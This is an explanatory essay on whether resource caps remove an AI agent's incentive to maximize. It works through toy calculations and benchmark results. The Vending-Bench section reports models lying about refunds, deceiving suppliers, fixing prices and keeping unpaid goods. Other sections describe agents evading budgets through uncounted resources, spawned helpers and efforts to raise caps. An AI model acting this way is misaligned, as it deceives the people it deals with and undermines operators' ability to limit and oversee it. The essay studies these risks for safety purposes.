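# Whether resource caps remove an AI agent's incentive to maximize or relocate it

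## What a resource cap is meant to do

A resource cap, or budget, limits how much of some counted resource an AI agent may use, such as money, computing time, elapsed time or number of actions. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps. It makes a plan, runs code or uses other tools, and decides what to do next based on the results. People who deploy agents cap them for ordinary reasons, such as keeping bills predictable. In discussions of AI safety, a cap is also meant to stop an agent from pursuing its goal without end and to the detriment of other people.

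Suppose an operator tells a research agent to improve the accuracy of a machine-learning model and gives it 100 GPU-hours and a Friday deadline. (A GPU-hour is one hour of use of one GPU, the kind of processor usually used to train such models.) The goal has no natural end, since a slightly better model is nearly always possible. The cap is meant to supply one. By Friday the agent has used its compute and hands over its best model, so the open-ended goal has become a finite job. The objection is that the cap limits only the resources the agent uses. An agent that aims for the highest accuracy it can get has the same aim with 100 GPU-hours as with 10,000, so the cap relocates the incentive to maximize without weakening it.

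Jobs like this already exist. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU to raise a small language model's score on one test as far as they could, and let them choose the data and training method. *RSI-Prime* (2026) assessed its own agents on a later version of the benchmark, which has the same budget.

### Objectives, maximizers and binding caps

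An objective is the quantity an agent uses to rank outcomes or plans. For the research agent, it is the accuracy of the finished model, in per cent. Since no plan has a certain result, the standard way to rank plans is by expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Suppose the model now scores 70 per cent, and a new training method has an even chance of raising that to 84 per cent or leaving it unchanged. The expected accuracy with the new method is 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 70 = 77 per cent.

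A maximizer is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected value of its objective, however small the margin. An agent can maximize a modest objective as strictly as an ambitious one.

Here are four plans for the research agent, with invented numbers. The last plan runs thorough tuning and the new method separately and keeps whichever model scores higher, assuming that the success of one does not affect the other.

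| Plan | GPU-hours | Possible accuracy (probability) | Expected accuracy | Chance of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tuning | 20 | 76 (40%) or 71 (60%) | 73 | 40% |
| Thorough tuning | 100 | 77 (80%) or 72 (20%) | 76 | 80% |
| New method | 100 | 84 (50%) or 70 (50%) | 77 | 50% |
| Both | 200 | 84 (50%), 77 (40%) or 72 (10%) | 80 | 90% |

With no cap, a maximizer of accuracy runs both. If it can use only 100 GPU-hours, it falls back on the new method. A cap is binding when it changes the plan in this way, because the agent would use more without it. A cap of 300 GPU-hours would not bind here, and if all four plans finish by Thursday, the Friday deadline does not bind either. Whether a cap binds therefore depends on its size, the plans available to the agent, and how the agent ranks them.

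The ten-hour cap in *PostTrainBench* often did not limit how long agents worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a twenty-hour limit, but dropped the experiment because agents so often stopped before the tenth hour. The agents still had something to gain from more time. Among those on the same software framework, longer runs went with higher scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score was still rising with budgets of up to ten hours, though Claude Opus 4.5's levelled off at about five. A maximizer, as just defined, would have kept working while more time could improve its score.

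The maximizer is an idealization, and some writers think it is the wrong one for agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) starts from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that we should judge a decision relative to the limits its maker faced. On this account, an agent generally cannot compute the best course over all possible futures, so it produces one that looks adequate given what it knows and has. It also has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to spend on deciding. The objection to caps is about agents that are close to maximizers, so its force for any real system depends on how closely that system resembles one.

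### Four things called a cap

People use "cap" for at least four arrangements, and each of them changes a different part of the agent's decision.

One kind of cap is a ceiling on the objective. If the operator only needs a model that reaches 75 per cent accuracy, and one success is enough, the objective becomes 1 if the model gets there and 0 if it does not. The expected value of a plan is then its chance of success. Without the ceiling, the new method beat thorough tuning in expected value, 77 to 76. With the ceiling, it loses by 0.5 to 0.8, because an accuracy of 84 is worth no more than an accuracy of 75. But the ceiling does not limit GPU-hours. If 200 are available, the agent still runs both plans, because together they have a 0.9 chance of success.

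A limit stated only in the instructions, such as "use at most 100 GPU-hours", leaves all four plans physically possible. It changes only what the agent knows about the operator's wishes, so the result depends on how the agent treats it. If the agent treats the limit as a condition every acceptable plan must meet, it picks the new method. If it ranks plans by accuracy alone, it runs both.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that lets a developer tell Claude, Anthropic's language model, how many tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes) it has for a whole job, including its reasoning and the results its tools return. Claude sees a running countdown and paces itself by it. The documentation calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may overrun if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. How well agents keep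 to such limits depends on their training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents often exceeded the budget in their prompt when their training had attached no consequence to overspending.

The operator can also add a compute penalty to the objective, so that each GPU-hour lowers the score and the agent itself weighs compute against accuracy. At a penalty of 0.02 accuracy points per GPU-hour, running both is still best, at 80 − 4 = 76. At 0.04 the new method is best, with 73, and at 0.06 light tuning is best, with 71.8. The operator sets the penalty rate instead of a limit of 100, and the amount of compute used depends on that rate and the available plans.

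Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction for the training of neural networks. A constraint has a stated level, and a solution that violates it is inadmissible however well it scores otherwise. With a fixed penalty, the developer sets only a coefficient, and the level the system reaches is a by-product. They also worry that lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning, although it relaxes the requirement just as surely as raising a stated limit, which is a visible decision. This worry applies to agents too. They do not object to penalties where the requirement is negotiable. An operator who merely prefers runs that use fewer resources may want a penalty and no limit.

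An agent penalized for using compute is still a maximizer, with accuracy minus the penalty as the quantity it maximizes. It may search less hard, though, because looking for a better plan also uses compute. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that, for this reason, an agent could maximize expected value in the strict sense and still search only mildly among its strategies.

Finally, the environment can enforce the limit. Say the research agent's jobs go through a scheduler that refuses any work beyond the hundredth GPU-hour. The agent then can't run both methods, whatever it prefers and whether or not it has read its instructions. Three plans remain, and it picks the new method. It still ranks 80 above 77, and would choose the larger plan if the scheduler allowed it.

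Operators often combine these arrangements. Anthropic's interface also enforces a maximum number of output tokens, at which the response breaks off. A model given only a stated budget may exceed it, and one subject only to the enforced limit may stop mid-sentence, so the documentation recommends setting both. The enforced limit applies to each request separately, while the task budget covers the whole job, which may take many requests.

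The operator's order to the research agent contains only a stated limit. The operator has not yet decided whether a scheduler will enforce it, whether unspent hours should count in the agent's favour, or whether some accuracy short of the maximum is enough. People arguing about caps misunderstand each other when one side means a limit enforced by a scheduler and the other means a limit stated in the prompt.

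### Bounded tasks and bounded services

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, offers a more careful version of the hope that a cap makes a job finite. It defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy "as fully as possible" while working on only a bounded region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" meets none of these conditions, because it covers paperclips anywhere and at any future time, and more effort always gives a more preferred result.

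Arbital's definition requires that a limited amount of effort be enough to satisfy the goal as fully as possible. If the research agent is given 100 GPU-hours and told to get the highest accuracy it can, it stops when the hours run out, but another 100 hours would satisfy the goal further. The goal therefore does not meet the definition, even though the cap limits the agent's effort. "Reach 75 per cent" looks much more like a task, although the same entry uses the example of a broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron to argue that a goal of this form can fail the definition too.

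The requirement also applies below the top-level goal. According to Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an AI with this property wants or tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organization. An AI with a goal it can finish would still violate this requirement if one of its subprocesses kept improving memory efficiency without limit. A similar problem can arise when an agent builds helpers. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a lazy AI to a lazy person who does just enough to finish a job, but who might find it about as easy to build a harder-working mind to do the job instead. The piece expresses doubt that training would reliably keep a lazy AI from wanting to build one that is not lazy.

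Eric Drexler approached bounded work from engineering. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) started from what AI systems were already doing, which was performing tasks, or in his preferred term providing services, "in bounded time with bounded resources". He granted that many of these services would be agents, but agents that pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. His main example, in the talk and in his technical report of the same title (2019), is translation. A translation system takes in one piece of text at a time and produces another. Knowing a great deal of history and chemistry may help it translate better, but it needs no plans for the world beyond the text. In the report, Drexler argues more generally that a system optimized for tasks with a bounded time horizon, however intelligent, need not have the open-ended goals that call for self-preservation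 or for acquiring resources. Economic competition also requires systems to deliver within bounded times and resources, and Drexler thinks that hard optimization under such conditions tends to narrow a system.

Drexler's phrase includes both bounded goals and bounded resources, but a resource cap provides only the second. An operator can limit nearly any agent's resources from outside, whereas whether its goals are bounded depends on what the agent is after. Drexler's own example of a nasty scenario is a reinforcement-learning system let loose on the internet to maximize money without checks, and a spending limit would leave that system's goal unchanged. The case for caps as a safety measure therefore needs either an argument that bounded resources are enough on their own or a way to bound the goal as well.

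### The four mechanisms of the objection

The objection relies on the notion of an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to bring something about because it serves the objective, and not because the agent values it in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the general point conditionally: more resources, continued operation or greater freedom of action can acquire instrumental value for a system that has none of them as a final goal, and whether this happens depends on the system and on its constraints. A resource cap is one such constraint. Those who doubt that it removes the incentive to maximize point to four things that a maximizer would do under it:

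1. Inside the budget, it pushes every variable that helps the objective as far as the cap allows.
2. It draws on uncounted resources, meaning anything that helps it reach the objective but that nobody charges to the budget, such as a colleague's time or a free account on someone else's computers.
3. Where the cap binds, it has an instrumental incentive to get the cap raised or disabled.
4. Where the objective has a highest possible value, it spends what is left of the budget on reducing its residual doubt, which is the probability, by its own estimate, that it has not achieved the task.

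## How a maximizer behaves inside the budget

Under an enforced cap, a research agent that maximizes picks the best plan still open to it. Mathematicians call this constrained maximization. Write U(p) for the expected value of the objective under a plan p, c(p) for the plan's cost in the counted resource, and B for the budget. The agent's problem is then:

maximize U(p) over all plans p with c(p) ≤ B

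The budget B appears only in the condition, so changing it adds plans to the list or removes them without reordering the rest. How the agent uses its 100 hours depends on how each thing it controls affects U and c.

### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose the agent can use its GPU-hours in two ways. It can spend x hours running a filter that cleans the training data, and y hours training the model. Both have diminishing returns, and an amount of time spent on training is worth twice as much as the same amount spent on cleaning. On an invented scale of points:

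U = √x + 2√y, with x + y ≤ 100

A little more cleaning adds about 1/(2√x) points per hour, and a little more training adds about 1/√y. If these rates differ, the agent gains points by moving time to the more productive activity. The rates are equal at the best split, so √y = 2√x, or y = 4x. The agent therefore cleans for 20 hours and trains for 80.

| Cleaning (hours) | Training (hours) | Value of U |
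|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 22.14 |
| 20 | 80 | 22.36 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.21 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

The same reasoning works for any budget B. The agent puts one fifth into cleaning and four fifths into training, which gives the best achievable value, √(B/5) + 2√(4B/5) = √(5B). For B = 100, that is √500, or about 22.4.

The agent spends the whole budget because its best score, √(5B), keeps rising with B. Stopping at 99 hours would lower its score from 22.36 to 22.25. The value of one more hour, called the shadow price, determines how much the agent would gain from a higher cap. The agent also optimizes differences that an engineer would ignore. It prefers 20 hours of cleaning and 80 of training to 21 and 79, although the difference is less than 0.002 points. With a cap of 10 hours, it keeps the same proportions, cleaning for 2 hours and training for 8.

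### A variable that nobody charges for

Now add something that neither the objective nor the budget mentions. The agent's jobs read their data from a file server that a whole department shares, and the agent can have them send up to 1,000 extra requests per second. Extra requests keep the GPUs slightly busier, so each one improves the finished model by 0.001 points. The scheduler counts GPU-hours and ignores requests. If z is the number of extra requests, the value of a plan is now:

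U = √x + 2√y + 0.001z, with x + y ≤ 100 and z between 0 and 1,000

The best split of the hours is still 20 and 80, since z takes no hours from either activity. The best z is 1,000, which brings the total to 23.36. Even if each request added only a millionth of a point, the best z would still be 1,000, because making one fewer request would lower the total and save nothing that the scheduler counts. Meanwhile, the rest of the department waits for its files, but that delay is not included in U or counted against B.

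A maximizer does not drive every quantity it controls to an extreme. The hours of cleaning and training, for example, settle at intermediate values. The load on the server goes to its limit because increasing it never hurts the objective and uses nothing that the budget counts.

The answer changes if either reason is removed. If the server began to slow the agent's own jobs above 400 extra requests, the agent would stop at 400. If the scheduler deducted a hundredth of a GPU-hour for each extra request, 1,000 of them would use up ten hours. The remaining 90 hours would be worth √450, or 21.21, and the requests would raise the total to 22.21. The agent gets 22.36 with no extra requests, so it would send none, which is also an extreme but is what the department would choose.

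But counting a resource doesn't always prevent extremes. The agent divides its time between cleaning and training because both have diminishing returns. If every hour of cleaning added one point and every hour of training added two, the agent would spend all 100 hours training.

A goal that the agent has already met is another exception. Suppose the operator has no use for more than 20 points, and U stops rising there. Without extra requests, 80 hours are enough, since √(5 × 80) = 20. An agent that is certain of this result has no reason to spend the other 20 hours, to save them, or to spare the file server. If it has any doubt, it still has a use for the spare hours.

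### Why unlisted things suffer

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. The word "often" allows for the exceptions above, and "unconstrained" excludes whatever a cap already covers. In the longer passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Russell separately warned that a capable enough system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources to succeed at its task. A cap directly addresses that second warning, but it doesn't limit variables that it doesn't count.

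Russell's remark does not explain why a system would change a variable that its objective does not depend on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a reason and a proof in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot optimizes a proxy objective that includes only some of those attributes. A constraint makes it impossible to have more of everything at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest value the constraint allows, or comes arbitrarily close to it.

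Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the slack this creates in the constraint to raise a listed attribute, and score higher on the proxy, so the state would not be final. On the file server, the constraint is the server's capacity, and the unlisted attribute is the share of that capacity colleagues get.

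Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers would do best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. In the version where none of the four can fall below zero, a system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The floor of zero on diversity and well-being limits the loss in this version.

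They concede that the result about floors is unsurprising and that the final state need not even be bad. In their model, the loss can grow without limit only if two further conditions hold. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition is easy to meet when returns diminish, because the human gains less and less from each increase in the listed attributes while the unlisted ones keep falling.

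The theorem assumes that the robot finishes optimizing and describes where it ends up. The constraint in the model limits what the world can contain, whereas a resource cap limits the agent itself. An agent with 100 GPU-hours may therefore stop long before it finishes, and the theorem does not cover how much damage it does before then.

### When running out of budget ends the run

GPU-hours run down on a schedule that the agent can plan around. A budget of money can also run out through bad luck, and if the agent must then stop, the cap changes how much risk is worth taking. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyse budgets of this kind in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. In their model, gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and an agent whose budget reaches zero must stop. The agent therefore cannot lose more than it has left, so with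 a budget of 10, it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. They call this limited liability, after the rule that protects a company's owners from its debts.

In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's remaining patience, measured in points of satisfaction. The assistant can reply in three ways.

| Reply | Possible results (probability) | Expected value | Expected value to an agent with 10 points left |
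|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 (certain) | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With no limit on losses, the moderate answer is best. With 10 points left and one round to go, both bad results shrink to −10, and the extremely detailed answer has the highest expected value, at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The agent has no built-in preference for risk. It maximizes the sum of its gains and losses, and the cap cuts off the worst of the losses. With these numbers, the extremely detailed answer is best in the last round whenever fewer than 50 points remain.

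Having many rounds left has the opposite effect. Suppose that surviving this round is worth another 200 points, whatever budget remains afterwards. With 10 points left, asking for more detail is worth 1 + 200 = 201, the moderate answer 8 + 0.9 × 200 = 188, and the extremely detailed one 9 + 0.95 × 200 = 199. So the agent takes the safe option and asks for more detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of both results, and also show that an agent with a large enough budget chooses by expected reward alone. The same agent with the same objective can therefore avoid risk, ignore it or seek it, depending on how much budget it has left and how long that budget must last.

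Operators cannot fix this here by penalizing the disaster more heavily, because with 10 points left, a loss of 1,000 counts no more than a loss of 100. A larger reward for the safe reply can work, but the general guarantee requires an available action that shares no possible results with the dangerous one.

The human, however, may be liable for the full 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues worry about this gap, and illustrate it with an agent that manages money for a firm. Once the firm is bankrupt, the agent's rewards stop, but someone else still has the debts. The argument requires losses to come out of the same account whose exhaustion ends the run, so it applies much more to an agent with a trading balance than to one with a fixed allowance of GPU-hours. It also assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, which the researchers list as a limitation.

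### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* provides some evidence of how real models behave inside limits. A language model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It starts with $500 but can spend its takings on more stock, so the hard limit is the year rather than the starting sum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the job as managing inventory, orders, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Being honest with a supplier or refunding a customer affects the score only through the money it earns or loses.

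Several models have done well on this measure but badly on others. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cover two of the 2026 releases, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three more. The balances are averages over five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
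|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Told a customer that it had processed a refund when it had not; deceived suppliers about its purchase history; tried to coordinate prices with competitors |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids in dealings with suppliers; broke agreements with rival agents; ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Calculated fake price histories; misled suppliers about agreed terms |
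| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers, as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods that it had not paid for |

This is roughly what we would expect from the file server calculation. Honesty with a supplier, like the department's access to its files, is not included in the score, and a model can often gain by giving some of it up. The one-year limit and the small starting sum did not prevent this trade-off.

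But the models had also been told to maximize. Andon Labs describes the task as making as much money as the model can, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts) has told models to do whatever it takes to maximize their bank balance after one year. The title of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* correctly places the instruction before the cartel. A model that lies to a supplier under such a prompt may be doing what it thinks its operator asked for. The runs are therefore decent evidence of what an instruction to maximize can produce inside a limit, but much weaker evidence about an agent with an ordinary instruction and the same budget.

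The prompt cannot be the whole explanation either, because behavior on the benchmark varies from model to model. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, that version of Claude still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and showed none of their other bad practices, such as lying about refunds. It also performed worse than they did. The improvement in conduct did not last in Claude Fable 5, a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower quote and planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The three models in the September runs did not collude, though each deceived suppliers.

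Models that behaved worse did not always earn more. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5, so some of its lies may have been bad for business. A true maximizer would lie exactly when lying increased its profit. All the runs simulated a year from the same starting sum, so we can't tell from them whether a tighter limit would have made the models behave better or worse.

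### Extremes inside a small budget

A defender of caps can accept that an agent still maximizes inside its budget, but argue that a small budget may limit the harm this does. An agent with $500 and one vending machine may press its suppliers as hard as it can, but it can only press the few it deals with.

Some theory supports limiting how far an agent optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among several works that discuss limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of a misspecified objective. In their model, a robot that stays close enough to the starting state makes the human better off whenever it improves the proxy. The proxy must list the attributes that currently matter most to the human, relative to how much of the constraint they use, and weigh them as the human does. The robot must also be efficient, giving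 up an unlisted attribute only to gain something on its list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this result to propose a procedure in which the robot makes a small change and the human then revises the proxy or switches the robot off.

However, "close to the starting state" refers to how much the world has changed, while an operator's cap usually limits something else, such as GPU-hours. Suppose the department loses 0.01 points of work for each extra request to the file server. At full load, it loses 10 points so that the agent can gain 1. With 100 GPU-hours, the net result is 23.36 − 10 = 13.36 points. Cutting the budget to 10 GPU-hours reduces the value of the agent's work to √50, or 7.07, which the extra requests raise to 8.07. The department still loses 10, so the net result is −1.93 points, which is worse than if the agent had never run.

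A resource cap limits harm only when the harm needs a lot of the capped resource. Deleting a shared database, for example, takes one command and almost no computing time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, without their efficiency assumption, a robot may sacrifice an enormous amount of something its proxy leaves out for a tiny gain on the proxy. In that worst case, no running time is short enough to be safe, so the human's best guarantee is to switch the robot off at once.

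In their model, holding the unlisted attributes fixed would solve the problem, because any gain on the proxy would then be a gain for the human. They doubt that anyone can do this robustly for a large and unknown set of attributes. An operator who tries to include every harmful side effect in the budget has the same difficulty, because the budget protects people only if the list is complete.

Small budgets also add up. An operator running a thousand agents capped at $500 each can spend $500,000 in total, and a supplier who could absorb the losses from one dishonest customer may not survive a thousand of them.

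When exhausting the budget ends the run, a smaller budget can make the outcome worse. On its last round, the assistant with 60 points of patience left gives the moderate answer, which has an expected value of 7 to the person who bears every loss. With 10 points left, it gives the extremely detailed answer, which has an expected value of 4.5 to that person and a 5% chance of losing them 100.

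## Resources the budget does not count

A budget lists certain resources, sets a rate for each, and adds up what the agent has used. The research agent's budget lists only GPU-hours on the operator's scheduler. An unlisted resource adds nothing to a plan's total, c(p), however much of it the plan uses, so a maximizer keeps using more of it for as long as more helps.

The overloaded file server was also missing from the ledger, but it was a problem because overloading it harmed colleagues. A gap in the ledger can matter even when it harms nobody, because the cap no longer limits how much the agent has to work with. If the agent runs extra jobs at night on idle GPUs, no one loses anything, but the agent is no longer doing the 100-hour job its operator ordered.

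### A hundred hours on someone else's cluster

Suppose a neighbouring department lets anyone in the building run jobs on its cluster, and the agent can get 100 GPU-hours there before Friday. These hours are as useful as the agent's own, so it now has 200 to divide, and it spends 40 on cleaning and 160 on training. The operator's scheduler doesn't record the extra hours, so it still shows 100 used. With B counted hours and u uncounted ones, the best achievable value rises from √(5B) to √(5(B + u)). If B and u are both 100, it rises from about 22.4 to about 31.6.

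An operator who finds the agent's results too ambitious may respond by tightening the cap. Here is what happens if the 100 hours on the cluster remain available:

| Counted hours | Best value without the cluster | Best value with 100 uncounted hours | Value of the first uncounted hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.72 | 50.00 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 22.36 | 31.62 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 11.18 | 25.00 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 23.45 | 0.35 |

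An uncounted hour does the same work as a counted one, so the first uncounted hour is worth the budget's shadow price, which is the value of one more counted hour. That value rises as the cap tightens, and so does the value of later uncounted hours. Cutting the cap from 100 hours to 10 makes the first hour on the cluster worth about three times as much and raises the gain from all 100 cluster hours from about 9.3 points to 16.4. The cut also limits the agent much less than the operator expects. Without the cluster, the value of the agent's work would fall by more than two thirds, but with the cluster it falls by only about a quarter. An agent with 10 counted hours and the cluster does slightly better than one that keeps strictly to 100 counted hours.

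The result depends on the uncounted resource being a substitute for the counted one. Suppose instead that a colleague labels data by hand, that the labels are useless until the agent trains on them, and that the finished model is worth √(GPU-hours × hours of labelling) points. Then 25 hours of the colleague's time are worth 50 points to an agent with 100 GPU-hours, but only 25 points to an agent with 25 GPU-hours, so a tighter cap gives the agent less reason to seek the colleague's time. A very tight cap can also put an uncounted resource out of reach. If copying the data to the neighbouring cluster takes five counted hours, an agent with four can't use that cluster.

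An agent can also get extra input without using other people's computers. If a colleague agrees to clean as much data as the filter would in 20 GPU-hours, the best value rises to √600, or 24.5. If the scheduler gives every agent its own allowance of 100 hours, an agent that starts three helpers has 400 hours in total and reaches 44.7. An agent with a money budget can order computing time now and pay next month, or sign up for free trials. If the ledger closes on Friday night, the agent can deliver its model on time along with a job that keeps improving it over the weekend, using hours counted in next week's ledger.

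The agent can do all of this without lying or breaking into anything. A sensible employee would ask a colleague for a clean copy of the data, and many operators would be glad if the agent did the same. But if the operator chose 100 hours to keep the job small, the limit has failed to do that.

### What one unit buys

Even when a budget counts a resource, someone has to choose the unit. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. The benchmark gives a language model a contest of six problems and one budget to share among them. It has 50 contests each in olympiad-style mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one. Difficulty is judged by how much three reference models wrote when they solved the problem without a budget. Wang and colleagues first measured how much each model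 used on whole contests with no budget, then gave it 20 or 80 per cent of that amount.

In contests without tools, the budget is a number of output tokens. In contests with tools, the model works at a command line, and the budget is a number of commands that compute something, such as running a script, compiling a program or searching a file. Each of these commands counts once, however many operations it contains. The budget does not count writing a program to a file, recording an answer, or the model's reasoning in text between commands. Once the budget runs out, the environment blocks further computing.

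Under this rule, ten small calculations in separate commands use ten units, while one script that does all ten and then checks a million candidates uses one. A maximizer with two units would write long programs, which uses no units, and run each once. It would have plenty of computation but few chances to look at a result and change course, because each new round of computing uses a unit. The environment does restrict bundling across problems, since the model has to declare which problem it is working on and can't run a command that touches several problems' files.

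The scores of two of the models suggest how unevenly this unit binds.

| Model and area | Commands, tight budget | Correct out of 6 | Commands, looser budget | Correct out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 8 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 7 | 2.60 | 28 | 4.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics | 1 | 4.46 | 6 | 4.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, programming | 4 | 2.24 | 16 | 4.52 |

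More commands helped a lot in programming, where a model has to compile, test and fix, but hardly mattered in mathematics. Opus 4.8 had a single command for six mathematics problems and still got four or five right, so it probably worked mostly in text, which the budget does not count. More tokens did help DeepSeek-V4-Pro in mathematics. Without tools, it averaged 2.34 correct answers with about 19,000 tokens and 3.94 with about 77,000. The setting without tools also removes the command line, so scores can't be compared between the two settings, but the effects of loosening each budget can. In mathematics, this model was short of tokens but not of commands. More commands did help GPT-5.5 in abstract reasoning, however, where its score rose from 1.80 to 4.72 when its allowance went from two commands to six.

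It is unclear whether the models exploited the rule by packing more work into each command. Ten annotators labelled failures and changes of strategy in 18,000 runs, but they had no category for this kind of bundling. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, DeepSeek-Chat did the opposite. It had ten commands for six programming problems and used all ten on one problem, which it failed to solve. Five of the ten went on writing and rewriting the program, although the rules don't count plain file-writing against the budget. It never opened the other five problems, four of which it had solved in separate single-problem runs with a budget of two commands each.

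Models often rationed their budgets poorly. For each model, Wang and colleagues used its runs on single problems to work out, with hindsight, the best split of the contest budget. In 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, area and budget, the hindsight split solved more problems on average than the model did. The remaining combination, Opus 4.8 with its single command, was a tie. Without tools, models also did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random.

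Some gap is expected because the hindsight split relies on knowing which problems the model can solve. Wang and colleagues also tried an equal split, which needs no such knowledge. Without tools and with the looser budget, it beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and four according to its results section. That comparison favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 separate attempts solved it within a sixth of the budget. Still, a model that rations its commands as badly as DeepSeek-Chat did is unlikely to be taking full advantage of the metering rule.

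### Tokens and tool calls in one price

An operator can depend less on any one unit of measurement by converting all resource use to money. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Its system, BATS, tells the agent how much budget remains and adapts the agent's planning to it, which improved accuracy under the same cap. The search tool and the tool that opens web pages each have their own cap, typically 100 uses. The agent may send several queries in one call, but each query counts as one use, so bundling them doesn't save any budget, unlike in *R³-Bench*.

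The combined cost of answering a question is:

total cost = cost of tokens + (number of uses of each tool × its price), summed over the tools

The token part of the cost follows the model provider's price list, with different rates for text the model reads, text it writes and text it has already processed. Each search or page view costs a flat tenth of a cent. Liu and colleagues point out that the two parts are connected, because the agent uses tokens to read whatever it retrieves.

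Liu and colleagues' own figures show that a cap on tool calls can cover only a small part of an agent's total cost. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, BATS averaged 87.3 searches and 13.6 page views per question, at a combined cost of about $1.10 for tokens and tool calls. At a tenth of a cent each, the searches and page views come to about 10 cents. Roughly nine tenths of the cost was tokens, which the cap does not limit directly. Liu and colleagues capped tool use because it determines how much outside information the agent can get, and because a sensible token limit is hard to set in advance for a task with many steps. They calculate the combined cost only afterwards, to compare methods. An agent under their cap can replace a search with a long stretch of reasoning without using any of its budget.

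If an operator capped the combined cost, that substitution would count against the cap. The formula would still cover only tokens and the listed tools, at whatever rates the operator enters, so a free search service would add nothing. It has no term for waiting time, the load on the websites the agent opens, or the time somebody spends checking its answer. These omissions matter little when comparing search methods, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted to do. They matter more when an operator uses the same figure to limit an agent's work.

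### How far a longer ledger helps

The operator can add many of the missing resources to the budget. The operator or a supplier already meters GPU-hours, tokens, storage and paid online services. Ordinary bookkeeping can cover several of the research agent's other routes. The operator can charge a helper's hours to the agent that started it, record a purchase when the agent places the order, and assign a weekend job to the task that queued it. Deciding what to charge is not difficult in these cases, though enforcement still requires the operator to record usage quickly enough.

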